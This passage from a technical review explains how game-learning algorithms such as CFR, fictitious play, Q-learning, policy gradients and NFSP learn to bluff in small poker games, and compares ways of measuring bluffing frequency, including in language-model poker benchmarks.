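In the second round, betting with Low loses two chips, and checking would have lost one. A's weighted regret for checking is 1/2, which brings the totals to 1/8 for betting and 3/8 for checking. In the third round, A therefore bets Low one time in four, and in the fourth A does not bluff.

As with fictitious play, the guarantee applies to averages. Rawat reports that the average CFR strategy approaches equilibrium with an error that shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the guaranteed error can take four times as many rounds. A variant called CFR+ resets negative totals to zero after each round, so an action that has done badly for a long time can quickly come back into use. It also gives later rounds more weight in the average. Bowling and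 colleagues used CFR+ to essentially solve two-player limit Texas Hold'em in 2015.

### A bet has to change beliefs

Rawat tested three methods on Kuhn's game for 2,000 rounds. The table shows the total, in chips per hand, that best-responding opponents could win against the two players' average strategies.

| Rounds | CFR+ | CFR | Fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.324 |
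| 500 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.331 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.332 |
| 2,000 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.333 |

Both forms of CFR came close to equilibrium, but fictitious play got stuck. This does not contradict Robinson's proof, because Rawat's version, unlike the one she analysed, calculated best responses as if the opponent's possible cards were equally likely, whatever the opponent had just done.

In the high-low game, the same mistake would make B treat every bet as equally likely to come from High or Low. Calling would appear to break even and folding would lose a chip, so B would always call. A would respond by never bluffing, so every bet would come from High, but B would keep calling and lose two chips each time.

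The same reasoning explains the figure of 0.33 in Kuhn's game. A player with a queen who ignores what a bet reveals thinks the opponent is equally likely to have the jack or the king, so always calls. Nobody then gains by bluffing with a jack. Suppose both players call every bet with a queen, never bet a jack or a queen, and always bet a king. Under Kuhn's rules, the best response against either player wins 1/6 of a chip per hand, mainly by folding queens to bets and betting kings. The two winnings add up to 1/3, which matches the level at which the simulation stalled.

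If a bet does not make the caller think a strong card is more likely, the caller has no reason to fold, and bluffing disappears. CFR prevents this by weighting each card the bettor (A) could hold by how often A bets with it. When A stops bluffing, Low gets no weight in the caller's (B's) calculation, so calling looks worse than folding, and B's regret for not folding builds up until B starts to fold.

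An agent that learns only from chips can get the same information from experience without calculating these weights. If B records what happens after a bet separately, the results of its calls already reflect how often those bets come from Low. A chip-based learner needs to separate its experience by the opponent's last action and have enough of that experience.

### Forgone payoffs and averages

The rules in this comparison need different information, and they reach equilibrium in different senses.

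| Rule | What the agent needs | Current play in the high-low game | Average play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-or-lose, μ = 0.5 | whether it won | B calls less and less | far from equilibrium |
| Replicator dynamics | payoffs | circles | equilibrium |
| Roth–Erev | payoffs | slowly approaches equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Fictitious play | the opponent's past plans | jumps between extremes | equilibrium |
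| CFR | the rules and both strategies | can keep swinging | equilibrium |

The win-or-lose rule fails because it ignores forgone payoffs, which are what the actions not taken would have earned. In real poker these are often hidden, since a player who folds does not see what a call would have won. In the high-low game, however, half of the problem is easy because checking Low always loses one chip, as does folding to a bet.

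An agent could therefore measure every result relative to −1 instead of zero. A bluff then gains 2 or loses 1, a call gains 3 or loses 1, and both average zero at the equilibrium rates. In larger games, the value of checking or folding a hand can depend on what the opponent does, so the agent has to estimate that value.

An agent that knows its forgone payoffs can still fail to learn equilibrium bluffing. Funai (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Foregone Payoff Information in Normal Form Games*, adds these payoffs to Roth–Erev learning. Under certain conditions, the agents end up choosing each action in proportion to its expected payoff. This fits the equilibrium of standard Matching Pennies, where both actions have the same expected payoff and each player should choose them equally often. In the high-low game, betting and checking Low also have the same expected payoff at equilibrium,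 but A should bet Low only one time in three. An agent that chose in proportion to expected payoff would bet Low half the time at that point, so it could not stay at the equilibrium.

Payoffs alone do not hold play at the equilibrium rates, so strategies swing around them. Averaging over many rounds cancels the swings. A CFR program can store its average strategy and play that against opponents. An ordinary learner plays its current strategy, so to play well from hand to hand, it needs something that damps the swings, such as WoLF's uneven learning speeds.

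### Choosing between ready-made strategies

Other poker simulations use learning rules to choose between complete strategies instead of separate actions. In *Factors in Learning Dynamics Influencing Relative Strengths of Strategies in Poker Simulation*, Foote and colleagues (2023) gave 200 agents two ways to play a two-player form of Texas Hold'em with a single round of betting. An agent using the hand-based strategy looked up its chance of winning with its two cards. An agent using the random strategy picked a number between 29% and 85% and treated it as its chance of winning. Both kinds of agent then made the bet with the highest expected value, which meant going all-in if their supposed chance was at least 50%.

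Each agent used a form of Roth–Erev learning, in which it drew its strategy from an imaginary urn of marbles and then added marbles according to the result. The simulation lasted 10,000 epochs, or about a million hands. Each agent started with 10,000 chips and played one hand per epoch on average.

| Marbles added after a hand | Result |
|---|---|
| one for a win, none for a loss | neither strategy took over |
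| the number of chips won, none for a loss | random play gained ground |
| chips won or lost, plus 10,000 | hand-based play reached 54% of marbles |
| the same, while forgetting 1% of old marbles per hand | hand-based play reached 70% |

Hand-based agents won only 49.8% of their hands against random ones, so counting wins could not separate the strategies. Counting the size of wins favoured random agents because they played many weak hands aggressively. They usually lost, but they won large pots when they were lucky, and their losses were not counted. Under the third rule, losing 100 chips added 9,900 marbles and losing the whole stack added none, so an agent benefited from folding bad hands before it lost many chips. Like the first two rules, the win-or-lose rule for single actions does not distinguish small losses from large ones.

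Only small amounts of forgetting helped. When agents forgot 5% or 10% of their marbles per hand, the population settled at between 50% and 60% hand-based play. Individual agents had locked into one strategy or the other, so only the population average resembled a mixed strategy.

Foote and colleagues did not model bluffing and left it for future work. Going by the range of numbers they drew from, their random agents went all-in with about 63% of their weakest hands, but they did so just as often with their strongest. No agent could choose a strategy that played good hands well and bluffed with some bad ones. The hand-based agents did not change their estimate of their chances after an opponent bet, much like the players in Rawat's stalled simulation. The results therefore show that the learning rule can determine whether agents learn to pay attention to their cards, which is a more basic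 skill than bluffing.

Marco Alberto Javarone made a similar comparison in an earlier paper, *Poker as a Skill Game* (2014). Agents that chose hands from a standard ranking beat random players in 80% to 85% of two-player matches, which continued until one player had all the chips. Agents did not learn from their payoffs, although in one version those using the ranking could switch to random play after losing more than half their chips.

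In *Is Poker a Skill Game?* (2015), Javarone added a form of learning in which the loser of each contest copied the winner's strategy. When a contest was a full match, hand-based play took over the population even if very few agents started with it. When a contest was a single hand, it took over more than half the time only if more than 70% of agents used it at the start.

*Modeling Poker Challenges by Evolutionary Game Theory* (2016) explains the difference. Strong hands are rare, so an agent that waits for them folds often and wins only about 20% of single hands against a random player, but about 80% of full matches. Agents in this later model could also revise their strategy based on their own wins and losses, without copying anyone. The population still ended up entirely hand-based or entirely random, depending mainly on which strategy won more of its contests. Javarone's agents treated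 a small loss from folding the same as a large loss, so whether they learned to play well depended on how many hands they played before counting the result.

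## How is the frequency of bluffing measured?

Researchers can measure how often an agent bluffs by the share of its weak hands that it bets, the share of its bets that come from weak hands, or how often its opponents fold to those bets. The results can differ widely for the same agent, and all three depend on where the researcher draws the line between weak and strong hands.

### Four measures from one log

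The following invented log covers twelve hands of the high-low game, with antes and bets of one chip.

| Hand | A's card | A | B | A's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | bets | folds | +1 |
| 2 | Low | checks | | −1 |
| 3 | Low | checks | | −1 |
| 4 | High | bets | calls | +2 |
| 5 | Low | bets | folds | +1 |
| 6 | High | bets | calls | +2 |
| 7 | Low | checks | | −1 |
| 8 | High | bets | folds | +1 |
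| 9 | Low | checks | | −1 |
| 10 | High | bets | calls | +2 |
| 11 | Low | bets | calls | −2 |
| 12 | High | bets | calls | +2 |

A bluffs twice, in hands 5 and 11.

| Measure | Calculation | In the log | At equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting rate with the weakest hand | 2 bluffs ÷ 6 Lows | 33% | 33% |
| Share of all bets that are bluffs | 2 bluffs ÷ 8 bets | 25% | 25% |
| Success rate | 1 fold ÷ 2 bluffs | 50% | 33% |
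| Distance from the equilibrium rate | 33% − 33% | 0 | 0 |

The betting rate describes what A does with a particular card, while the share of bets that are bluffs also depends on how often A gets a good card. In McAdams's classroom game, where good cards are rarer, an equilibrium player bets only a sixth of the bad cards, but a quarter of the bets are still bluffs. The classroom game therefore has half as much bluffing as the other game when measured by betting rate, but the same amount when measured by share of bets.

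The success rate of bluffs depends mostly on B, who can't see A's card and so should fold to bluffs and value bets equally often in the long run. The rate should be compared with the break-even point, which depends on the stakes. Here, a bluff does better than a check if it succeeds more than a third of the time.

Twelve hands are far too few to measure how often an agent bluffs. An agent that bluffs with half its Lows would bluff exactly twice in six Lows, a rate of one third, 23% of the time. With 400 Lows, the standard error of the betting rate falls to about 2.4 percentage points, small enough to tell a rate of one third from one half.

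An observer who sees cards only at showdowns would also miss the bluff in hand 5 and find one bluff among five visible Lows. Observing more hands would not correct this undercount. At equilibrium, B folds to a third of A's bluffs, while every check leads to a showdown, so the observer would see A betting 25% of the visible Lows, when A actually bets 33% of all Lows.

Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, avoided this problem by revealing both players' cards after every hand. They had ten language models play 900,000 hands of two-player Texas Hold'em. Their main results include how often each model raised but not how often it bluffed, and raising rates are a poor substitute. When acting first, GPT-5.2 opened with a raise 92% of the time and GPT-5 mini 98% of the time, so both must have raised with many weak hands. Yet GPT-5.2 won the most chips overall and GPT-5 mini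 lost the most.

### A correct average with a predictable pattern

In the log, A bluffs at the right average rate but follows a simple pattern. A checks two Lows, bluffs with the third and starts again. B can discover this because every check shows B a Low.

Once B knows the pattern, B should fold to every bet until A has checked two Lows, since until then A bets only with High. B should then call every bet until the bluff appears. A wins with High and loses with Low, by one chip while B is folding and two while B is calling. A therefore breaks even, instead of earning the 1/3 of a chip per hand that equilibrium play would earn. An agent that never bluffed would also break even against a best-responding opponent.

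An agent that bluffed at random with a third of its Lows would have the same betting rate and the same share of bluffs, but B could not exploit it. Exploitability distinguishes the two agents if the best-responding opponent can use the record of earlier hands. Exploitability calculated from A's average bluffing rate alone is zero.

Winnings against a strong opponent may not reveal the problem either. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) tested language models against a poker program that plays close to equilibrium and doesn't adjust to its opponents. Their matches detect what they call expected-value mistakes, which are actions that lose chips even against a perfect opponent, but not frequency mistakes, which consist of taking a reasonable action too often or too rarely. The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the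 two forced bets that replace antes). When the program raised before the first shared cards were dealt, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its best hands. An opponent who noticed this could gain by folding whenever GPT-5.3 re-raised, but the match result doesn't include that gain.

Researchers can also measure how much an agent varies its actions, but an agent can vary its actions without bluffing. *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) groups an agent's decisions by betting round and seat, but not by cards, and scores each group as one minus the share of the most common action. By this formula, A scores 1 − 8/12 = 1/3 in the log, the same as an equilibrium player would on average. An agent that bet every High and checked every Low would score higher, at 1/2, even though it never bluffs and its bets reveal its card.

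Measuring the distance from the equilibrium rate also has a weakness, because some games have several equilibria, which can have different bluffing rates. In Kuhn's game, only the second player has a single equilibrium bluffing rate, as the full list of equilibria in *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) confirms.

Exploitability works in all these cases, but researchers report it on different scales. *BluffJAX* (2026), which tests learning programs on games with hidden information, gives a value of 0.4583 for completely random play in Kuhn's game. Under Kuhn's rules, a best-responding opponent wins an average of 1/2 chip per hand from a random player when the opponent acts first and 5/12 when the opponent acts second, and 0.4583 is the average of the two. Rawat adds the winnings from the two seats, so random play would score 0.917 on that scale.

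### Counting bluffs by DQN and CFR

Most research on poker programs reports winnings, not bluffs. Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025) set out to count bluffs directly in *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*. They trained two programs against each other. One was a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate how many chips each action will eventually earn and takes the action with the highest estimate. The other used CFR, the regret-based method, and played its average strategy.

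The researchers enlarged Leduc Hold'em from six cards to a full 52-card deck. Each player still receives one private card, and the players start with forced bets of one and two chips. Raises are two chips before the shared card appears and four afterwards, and each player can raise up to twice per round. A private card that pairs with the shared card beats any unpaired card, and suits break ties.

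The programs played 100,000 training games. CFR updated its strategy ten times before each game, and DQN updated its network after each game. CFR won between 50% and 54% of games during most of training. The programs then played another 100,000 games using what they had learned, and the researchers searched the records of these games for bluffs in two ways.

Their threshold rule in effect numbers the cards from 1, the two of clubs, to 52, the ace of spades. A raise counts as a bluff if the player's card is number 32 or lower (a nine or below) and does not form a pair. The bluff succeeds if the opponent immediately folds.

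Their statistical rule approximates a formal definition. A player with hand *h* is bluffing with action *a* if both of these conditions hold:

1. *s*(*h*) < the average of *s*(*h*′), where *s* measures the strength of a hand and *h*′ stands for the hands the opponent would expect after seeing *a*
2. *u*(*h*, *a*) > *u*(*h*, passive action), where *u* is the expected payoff and the passive action is a check or a call

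An action counts as a bluff if it makes the hand look stronger than it is and earns more than playing passively. Calculating everything an opponent should believe takes a lot of computing power, so the researchers instead compared each hand with the hands players had actually held when they took the same action in the same situation. A hand met the first condition if it was more than half a standard deviation below the average of those hands. They treated paired and unpaired hands separately, and if more than 70% of the raises in a situation were made with pairs, every raise with an unpaired hand met the first condition. For the second condition, they used payoffs from the games instead of expected payoffs.

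CFR attempted more bluffs than DQN by both rules, although the statistical rule found fewer bluffs overall. The success rates were close:

| | Threshold rule | Statistical rule |
|---|---|---|
| CFR's bluffs that made DQN fold | 36% | 37% |
| DQN's bluffs that made CFR fold | 34% | 39% |

Both programs usually called these raises before the shared card appeared and usually folded to them afterwards. Začiragić and colleagues took the similar success rates as a sign that bluffing comes from the game and not from the algorithm.

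The success rates are weak support for that conclusion, because each program's rate mainly reflects how readily the other folds. They also don't show whether the bluffs were worth making. If a four-chip bluff always loses when called, it must succeed half the time in a pot of four chips to do as well as giving up, but only a third of the time in a pot of eight. An average of 36% could therefore include profitable bluffs in large pots and unprofitable ones in small pots. CFR has a slightly higher success rate than DQN under the threshold rule, but a slightly lower one under the statistical rule.

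### What the two rules count as bluffs

The threshold rule covers 32 of the 52 cards, including six from the upper half of the pack (the four nines and two of the eights). Over all possible deals, a nine wins between 54% and 60% of showdowns against a random card, depending on its suit. A raise with a nine before the shared card appears is therefore closer to a value bet than a bluff. Opponents who call a raise may hold better cards than average, but probably only slightly better, because these programs rarely folded at that stage.

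By this rule, CFR bluffed more often as its cards got better, with a peak at ranks 7 to 9, just below the cut-off. An agent that raised more often with better cards would produce the same pattern. Začiragić and colleagues compare the pattern to the way people bluff with hands that still have some chance of winning. However, every card has the same 3 in 51 chance of pairing with the shared card, so a nine, though higher than a three, is no more likely to improve. Data on how often CFR raised with tens and higher cards would show whether its raising kept increasing past the cut-off. By the statistical rule, CFR's bluffs peaked at ranks 5 to 7 instead, so where the peak falls depends partly on the rule.

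The statistical rule has a different problem because it compares each raise with other raises. The next table applies both rules to the raises that three invented agents make before the shared card appears. It assumes that each agent gets each card equally often, that the statistical rule compares an agent's raises only with each other, and that every raise meets the payoff condition.

| The agent raises with | Counted by the threshold rule | Counted by the statistical rule |
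|---|---|---|
| tens and better | 0% of raises | 35% of raises |
| tens and better, plus twos | 17% | 17% |
| every card | 62% | 35% |

The first agent never bluffs, but its tens and most of its jacks are weak compared with its other raises, so the statistical rule counts them as bluffs. As a result, it appears to bluff twice as often as the second agent, which does bluff with its twos. The payoff condition would not correct this error, because a good value bet also earns more than a call.

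The formal definition counts a bet as a bluff only if betting does better than checking, which can exclude real bluffs at equilibrium. In the high-low game, A loses one chip on average with Low against an equilibrium opponent, whether A bets or checks. The definition would therefore count none of A's equilibrium bluffs.

An earlier version of the experiment, in Začiragić's bachelor's thesis *Bluffing tendencies in Leduc Hold'em* (2025), had the opposite result, with DQN bluffing far more than CFR. It used the ordinary six-card game and 10,000 training games. The thesis counts every raise with an unpaired jack or queen as a bluff, and jacks and queens make up four of the six cards. Most of CFR's bluffs were raises with a queen, the middle card. Neither program ever folded to a bluff before the shared card appeared, so none of the early bluffs won the pot immediately.

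The thesis also reports about 44,000 bluffs by DQN but only about 19,000 responses by CFR, although every raise requires a response. Začiragić acknowledges that the rule may have counted some noise as bluffs. The two experiments used different packs, cut-offs and lengths of training, and any of these differences could have reversed the ranking. Together, the experiments provide little evidence that CFR generally bluffs more than DQN.

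### Why CFR's rate is not a benchmark

Začiragić and colleagues trained their CFR agent against DQN, whereas standard CFR trains against itself. Their agent treated DQN's actions as given and reduced its own regret while DQN kept changing. If the agent had reached equilibrium, its raising rates would show how much DQN should bluff. Začiragić and colleagues suggest something like this when they explain that CFR must bluff to stay unpredictable and that DQN bluffs too little by comparison.

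Reducing regret against one opponent leads towards a best response to that opponent, so if DQN folded too often, CFR would learn to bluff more often than an equilibrium strategy would. Začiragić and colleagues also write that their training was too short to guarantee equilibrium play. A CFR agent trained against itself in the same 52-card game would be a better benchmark, and the game is small enough to calculate the exploitability of both programs.

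Random exploration can add accidental bluffs. DQN chose all its actions at random at the start of training, and this share then fell to 5%. Suppose an agent never chooses to raise with a nine or lower, but picks one of three actions at random in 5% of its decisions. It receives such a card in 62% of games. With one decision per game, it would make 100,000 × 0.62 × 0.05 × 1/3 ≈ 1,000 accidental bluffs in 100,000 games.

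DQN relied on its learned estimates in the final games, so these accidents should not have directly inflated its count. They could still have affected CFR, which had learned to respond to an opponent that sometimes raised at random. CFR's strategy may also contain leftover randomness, because CFR chooses each action with equal probability whenever none has a positive regret, as at the start of training, and its average strategy includes those early choices.

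### Looking for intentions

Researchers can also use a language model's written reasoning to separate deliberate bluffs from accidental ones. Singla and colleagues count a bet or raise as a bluff attempt if it comes after the first shared cards are dealt and the hand has less than a 35% chance of winning. They then use another language model to check whether the player's written reasoning treats the hand as weak. The final bluffing score combines the results of this check with the success rate, the choice of moments to bluff, and a comparison of weak calls with bluffs.

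Grok 4 had the highest score, 0.83 out of 1, but it attempted only six bluffs, four of which succeeded. With so few attempts, its long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 96%. The formula also has no target for how often a model should bluff. It uses the bluffing rate only in the comparison with weak calls, where more bluffing lowers the score.

Lin and Hou (2026), in *Readable Minds*, show that the measured frequency of bluffing depends heavily on the definition. Three agents based on the language model Claude played sessions of 100 hands, with or without a file for keeping notes on their opponents. Simple bluffs, meaning raises with weak hands, occurred in 14% to 25% of hands across all conditions, and in 14% to 20% without notes. Lin and Hou separately counted bluffs that an agent made because it predicted that a particular opponent would fold. These occurred in 18%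 of hands with notes and strategy advice, in 12% with only notes, and never without notes. Agents like those of Guazzini and Vilone, which store nothing about their opponents, could make only simple bluffs.

### One hand of Lerpa

Hurwitz and Marwala used a single example to support their claim that agents learn to bluff. Their agents played Lerpa, a game for four players who each receive three cards and decide in turn whether to play or fold. Those who play compete for three tricks, each worth one chip. Playing and winning no tricks costs three chips, while folding costs nothing.

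Each of Hurwitz and Marwala's agents used a neural network to predict the result of playing a hand. At first, a learning agent lost chips, stopped playing and so stopped learning, much as in the hot stove effect. Hurwitz and Marwala solved this by forcing it to play its first 200 hands. Any measure of bluffing would have to exclude these hands, since the agent could not fold weak cards.

For their example, Hurwitz and Marwala dealt the same cards repeatedly. An agent called Randy acted first and chose to play with one low trump and two other low cards. Ronald folded a poor hand, and then Roderick folded a very good one, with a high trump and an ace. The last agent, AIden, stayed in with two high trumps and won all three tricks. After enough repetitions, Randy began to fold, and Roderick immediately began to play. They concluded that Randy's bluff had been keeping Roderick out.

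Roderick's switch to folding suggests that playing a weak hand can drive out a better one, though he may also have folded because tricks are harder to win against two opponents than one, whatever cards Randy seemed to have. Randy lost three chips each time he played the weak hand and eventually learned to stop, so the bluff in this hand passes the presence test but fails the persistence and payoff tests.

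Hurwitz and Marwala's longer paper, *Multi-Agent Modeling Using Intelligent Agents in the Game of Lerpa* (2007), presents the same hand as its evidence of bluffing. It also describes agents with different attitudes to risk, which treated a loss of three chips as a loss of two or four. Opponents were warier of the cautious agents, which played only their best hands, than of the aggressive ones. This suggests that a cautious agent's occasional bluffs would be more likely to succeed, but neither paper reports how often agents played weak hands or how often opponents folded to them. A reader therefore can't calculate any of the four measures for these agents.

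## Do reinforcement-learning programs learn to bluff?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, programs improve by trial and error, guided by rewards. The rules of Guazzini and Vilone and of Roth and Erev are simple examples. Modern programs usually store their strategies in neural networks, so they can handle games with too many situations to list in a table. These programs certainly bet weak hands, but few studies besides that of Začiragić and colleagues count those bets, so evidence about their bluffing rates comes mostly from exploitability.

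### Q-learning and the best action

Q-learning, the method behind DQN, works in three steps.

1. For each situation, the program stores an estimate of how many chips each action earns on average.
2. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate. In a small share of decisions it picks at random, so that it keeps testing the alternatives.
3. After seeing the result, it moves the estimate for that action part of the way towards the result. If more decisions follow, the estimate also includes what the best of them should earn.

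In the high-low game, suppose A's estimates for betting and checking Low are both −1, their true values when B calls two thirds of the time. Each result moves the estimate for that action a tenth of the way toward the result. If B calls a bluff, the estimate for betting falls to −1.1, and A now checks Low except when it picks at random. Checking always earns −1, so its estimate stays at −1, and A bluffs again only through a random pick. If the next bluff succeeds, the estimate for betting rises to −1.1 + 0.1 × 2.1 = −0.89, and A starts betting every Low except when it picks at random.

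The program therefore alternates between rarely bluffing and usually bluffing, and cannot hold a rate of one in three. If it picks at random in 15% of decisions, it bets with a Low card either 7.5% or 92.5% of the time. With the same random choices on its High cards, its exploitability is 0.26 or 0.33 chips per hand. An agent that always bets with a High card and bets with a Low card half the time has an exploitability of only 1/12 (about 0.08) chips per hand.

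More accurate estimates would not help, because betting and checking are worth the same at equilibrium. Kuhn's game shows how much a player can lose by always making the same choice. The second player has two difficult decisions, whether to bluff with the jack after a check and whether to call a bet with the queen. The next table, calculated from the rules, lists what a first player who plays the best response wins with each card if the second player always makes the same choice and otherwise plays sensibly.

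| Second player | First player's jack | Queen | King | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never bluffs, never calls | −1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/6 |
| never bluffs, always calls | −1 | 0 | 3/2 | 1/6 |
| always bluffs, never calls | −1/2 | 0 | 3/2 | 1/3 |
| always bluffs, always calls | −1 | 0 | 3/2 | 1/6 |
| does each one time in three | −1 | −1/3 | 7/6 | −1/18 |

A program that always takes the highest-valued action may bluff with every jack or with none, but it can't bluff at the unexploitable rate. At best, such a fixed choice loses 1/6 of a chip instead of winning 1/18, an exploitability of 2/9.

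### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probability of each action directly instead of choosing a best action. In the simplest version, A keeps one number, θ, for Low and, when holding Low, bets with probability *b* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)).

1. A chooses at random, betting with probability *b*.
2. If A bet and the result was *r* chips, θ changes by step × *r* × (1 − *b*).
3. If A checked, θ changes by −step × *r* × *b*.

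With a step of 0.1 and *b* at 50%, single hands have the following effects.

| What happens | Chips | Change in θ | New chance of betting Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bets, B folds | +1 | +0.05 | 51.2% |
| A bets, B calls | −2 | −0.10 | 47.5% |
| A checks | −1 | +0.05 | 51.2% |

If B calls with probability *c*, the average change in θ is step × *b*(1 − *b*) × (2 − 3*c*). This is zero when *c* is 2/3, whatever *b* is. A policy-gradient program can therefore represent a bluffing rate of one in three, but learning against an opponent with a fixed *c* doesn't make it settle at that rate. When both players learn in small steps, their strategies circle the equilibrium, as they do under the replicator dynamics.

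### Dahl's argument against value-based learning

Dahl (2001), in *A Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Applied to Simplified Two-Player Texas Hold'em Poker*, gave two reasons why methods that estimate values, such as Q-learning, do not suit games with hidden information. First, a backgammon program that knows the value of every position can move to the best one, but a poker player cannot choose this way because they don't know which position they are in, as that depends on the opponent's cards. Second, optimal play may require random actions, and a program that always takes the highest-valued action never randomizes on purpose.

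Dahl proposed a gradient method with a "lagging anchor". The anchor is a running average of the player's earlier strategies, and it pulls the current strategy back towards itself:

new strategy = old strategy + step × [gradient + η × (anchor − old strategy)]

new anchor = old anchor + step × η × (old strategy − anchor)

The gradient is the direction in which the player's average winnings rise fastest, and η sets the strength of the pull.

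The following calculation, which is not in Dahl's paper, shows the anchor's effect in the high-low game. A wins (*c* + *b*(2 − 3*c*))/2 chips per hand on average. Let *u* be the distance of *b* from 1/3 and *v* the distance of *c* from 2/3. Without anchors, *u* changes at the rate −3*v*/2 and *v* at the rate 3*u*/2, so play moves in a circle and completes a lap every 2π/1.5 ≈ 4.2 units of time. With anchors, let *z* = *u* + i*v* and let *a* be the anchor's position on the same scale. Then *z*′ = (1.5i − η)*z* + η*a* and *a*′ = η(*z* − *a*). For any η below 0.75, all solutions shrink in proportion to e^(−η*t*). With η at 0.1, each lap is about a third smaller than the one before, and the bluffing rate converges to one in three.

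However, Dahl's poker experiment did not use the anchors. Two neural networks, one for each seat, played a form of Texas Hold'em with a single round of betting and a maximum pot of ten units. The networks learned from forgone payoffs. After each hand, the program revisited every decision, tried the other actions with the same cards, and shifted probability towards the actions that had done better.

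The networks first learned to play aggressively, because their untrained opponents folded too often. Later they stopped raising with weak hands. After 200,000 training games, the agent broke even against Dahl's best hand-made player. For each of the 169 types of starting hand, Dahl then searched for the best reply to the agent, and estimated that a perfect opponent would win only 0.005 units per game.

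Dahl suggested that this worked without anchors because the cards provide the randomness, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's equilibrium. His explanation also weakens his second argument against value-based learning. When there are many different hands, only a few borderline ones need random play, so a program that always takes the highest-valued action could come close to equilibrium if its estimates were right. Such a program is at the greatest disadvantage in tiny games such as Kuhn's, where all the bluffs come from a single card.

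### Averaging with neural fictitious self-play

Fictitious play solves the problem of extreme choices by averaging them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) applies this idea to neural networks. Each agent in its method, neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), has two networks. The first uses Q-learning to find a best response to the other players. The second learns to imitate all of the first network's past choices, so it stores an average strategy.

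In the high-low game, the Q-learning network might bet with every Low for a while and then check with every Low for twice as long. A third of the imitating network's examples with a Low would then be bets, so it would learn to bet a Low one time in three. The agent plays the average strategy 90% of the time and the best response the other 10%, and those best-response plays supply new examples to imitate.

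In Leduc Hold'em, NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06. An exact version of fictitious play typically needs about 1,000 passes through the whole game to reach the same level. Heinrich and Silver also trained DQN agents against each other, with an extra network that recorded their average play without affecting it. DQN's actual strategy was highly exploitable, and its average strategy did not approach equilibrium either. Heinrich and Silver attributed this to the data the agents learned from. DQN agents always play their latest best response, so they keep seeing the same narrow set of situations until their strategies suddenly change, whereas NFSP's opponents change slowly.

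Learning also depends on which of the agent's past choices are used to train the imitating network. Heinrich and Silver trained it on a random sample of the agent's entire history. When they used only recent choices instead, learning diverged. A network trained only on a recent run of checks, for example, would learn never to bluff.

In two-player limit Texas Hold'em, NFSP lost between 14 and 52 thousandths of a big blind per hand to the three best programs from a 2014 competition. A player who always folds would lose 750 thousandths. The version of NFSP in these matches always took the most probable action of its average strategy, so if the average strategy bluffed with some hand one time in three, this version never bluffed with it. Yet in matches against one of the three programs during training, this version lost about 20 thousandths per hand, while the average strategy lost about 50.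 A program can therefore do well against strong opponents while bluffing at the wrong rate with many individual hands.

### Adding a reward for variety

A program can stop the cycling by giving itself a small bonus for staying unpredictable, instead of averaging past strategies. This is a form of regularization, which discourages extreme strategies. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, magnetic mirror descent. Each update balances earning more against staying close to both a reference strategy and the previous strategy. If the reference strategy chooses all actions equally often, staying close to it works much like an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness.

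The bonus pulls play away from equilibrium as well as steadying it. In the high-low game, the effect can be calculated from the published rule. With small steps and a bonus of weight τ, the rule changes ln(*b*/(1 − *b*)) at the rate

(2 − 3*c*) − τ × ln(*b*/(1 − *b*))

where 2 − 3*c* is the advantage of betting Low. The other decisions follow the same pattern. If A bets High with probability *h*, the advantage of betting High is *c*, and B's advantage from calling a bet is (3*b* − *h*)/(*b* + *h*). Setting all three rates to zero gives the resting point. Near it, the bonus shrinks any swing in proportion to e^(−τ*t*), and a lap takes about 11 units of time.

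| Weight of bonus, τ | A bets Low | B calls | A's exploitability | Swing left after one lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 67% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 34% | 67% | 0.002 | 90% |
| 0.05 | 35% | 68% | 0.01 | 58% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 69% | 0.05 | about 10% |

With a weight of 0.2, A soon settles down but bluffs a little too often. Lowering the weight to 0.01 makes the agents' final strategies almost perfect, but they cycle many times before reaching them.

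Rudolph and colleagues suspected that earlier researchers had dismissed ordinary policy-gradient methods because they had set this bonus too low. They compared seven algorithms on five games with between 6 and 27 million distinguishable situations each, small enough for them to calculate exploitability exactly. For every combination of game and algorithm, they tried 50 settings three times each, then ran the best five ten more times each, for a total of 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps.

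The three general-purpose policy-gradient methods, including the widely used PPO, performed about equally well. NFSP sometimes matched them but usually did worse, as did R-NaD, a specialized regularized method. A CFR-based method was uncompetitive in every game. The most successful entropy weights were between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular libraries set them between 0 and 0.01.

None of the five games is poker. The closest is a form of Liar's Dice, in which players make claims about hidden dice and may challenge each other's claims. The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves, and in one of them the first player has a fixed plan that always wins, so that player doesn't need to randomize. The experiments show that policy gradients can reach lower exploitability than their rivals, but not that they learn to bluff at the right rate. On a scale where a win counts as 1,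 a test run of magnetic mirror descent still had an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in hidden tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in one version of hidden Hex. CFR+, working from the full rules, got below 0.002 in both games.

Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, proved that when a policy-gradient method trains by self-play in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, the best strategy it passes through gets close to an equilibrium of the regularized game. This "best iterate" need not be the last strategy. By the high-low calculation, A would bluff slightly more than one time in three at such an equilibrium.

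### Current results in small poker games

*BluffJAX*, a recent paper, tests two common methods on poker itself: PPO and PQN, a form of Q-learning that plays many games in parallel. Each method was trained in self-play on 10 million samples, with ten repetitions. In Kuhn's game, both became considerably less exploitable than random play, which has an exploitability of 0.4583, but their results kept oscillating.

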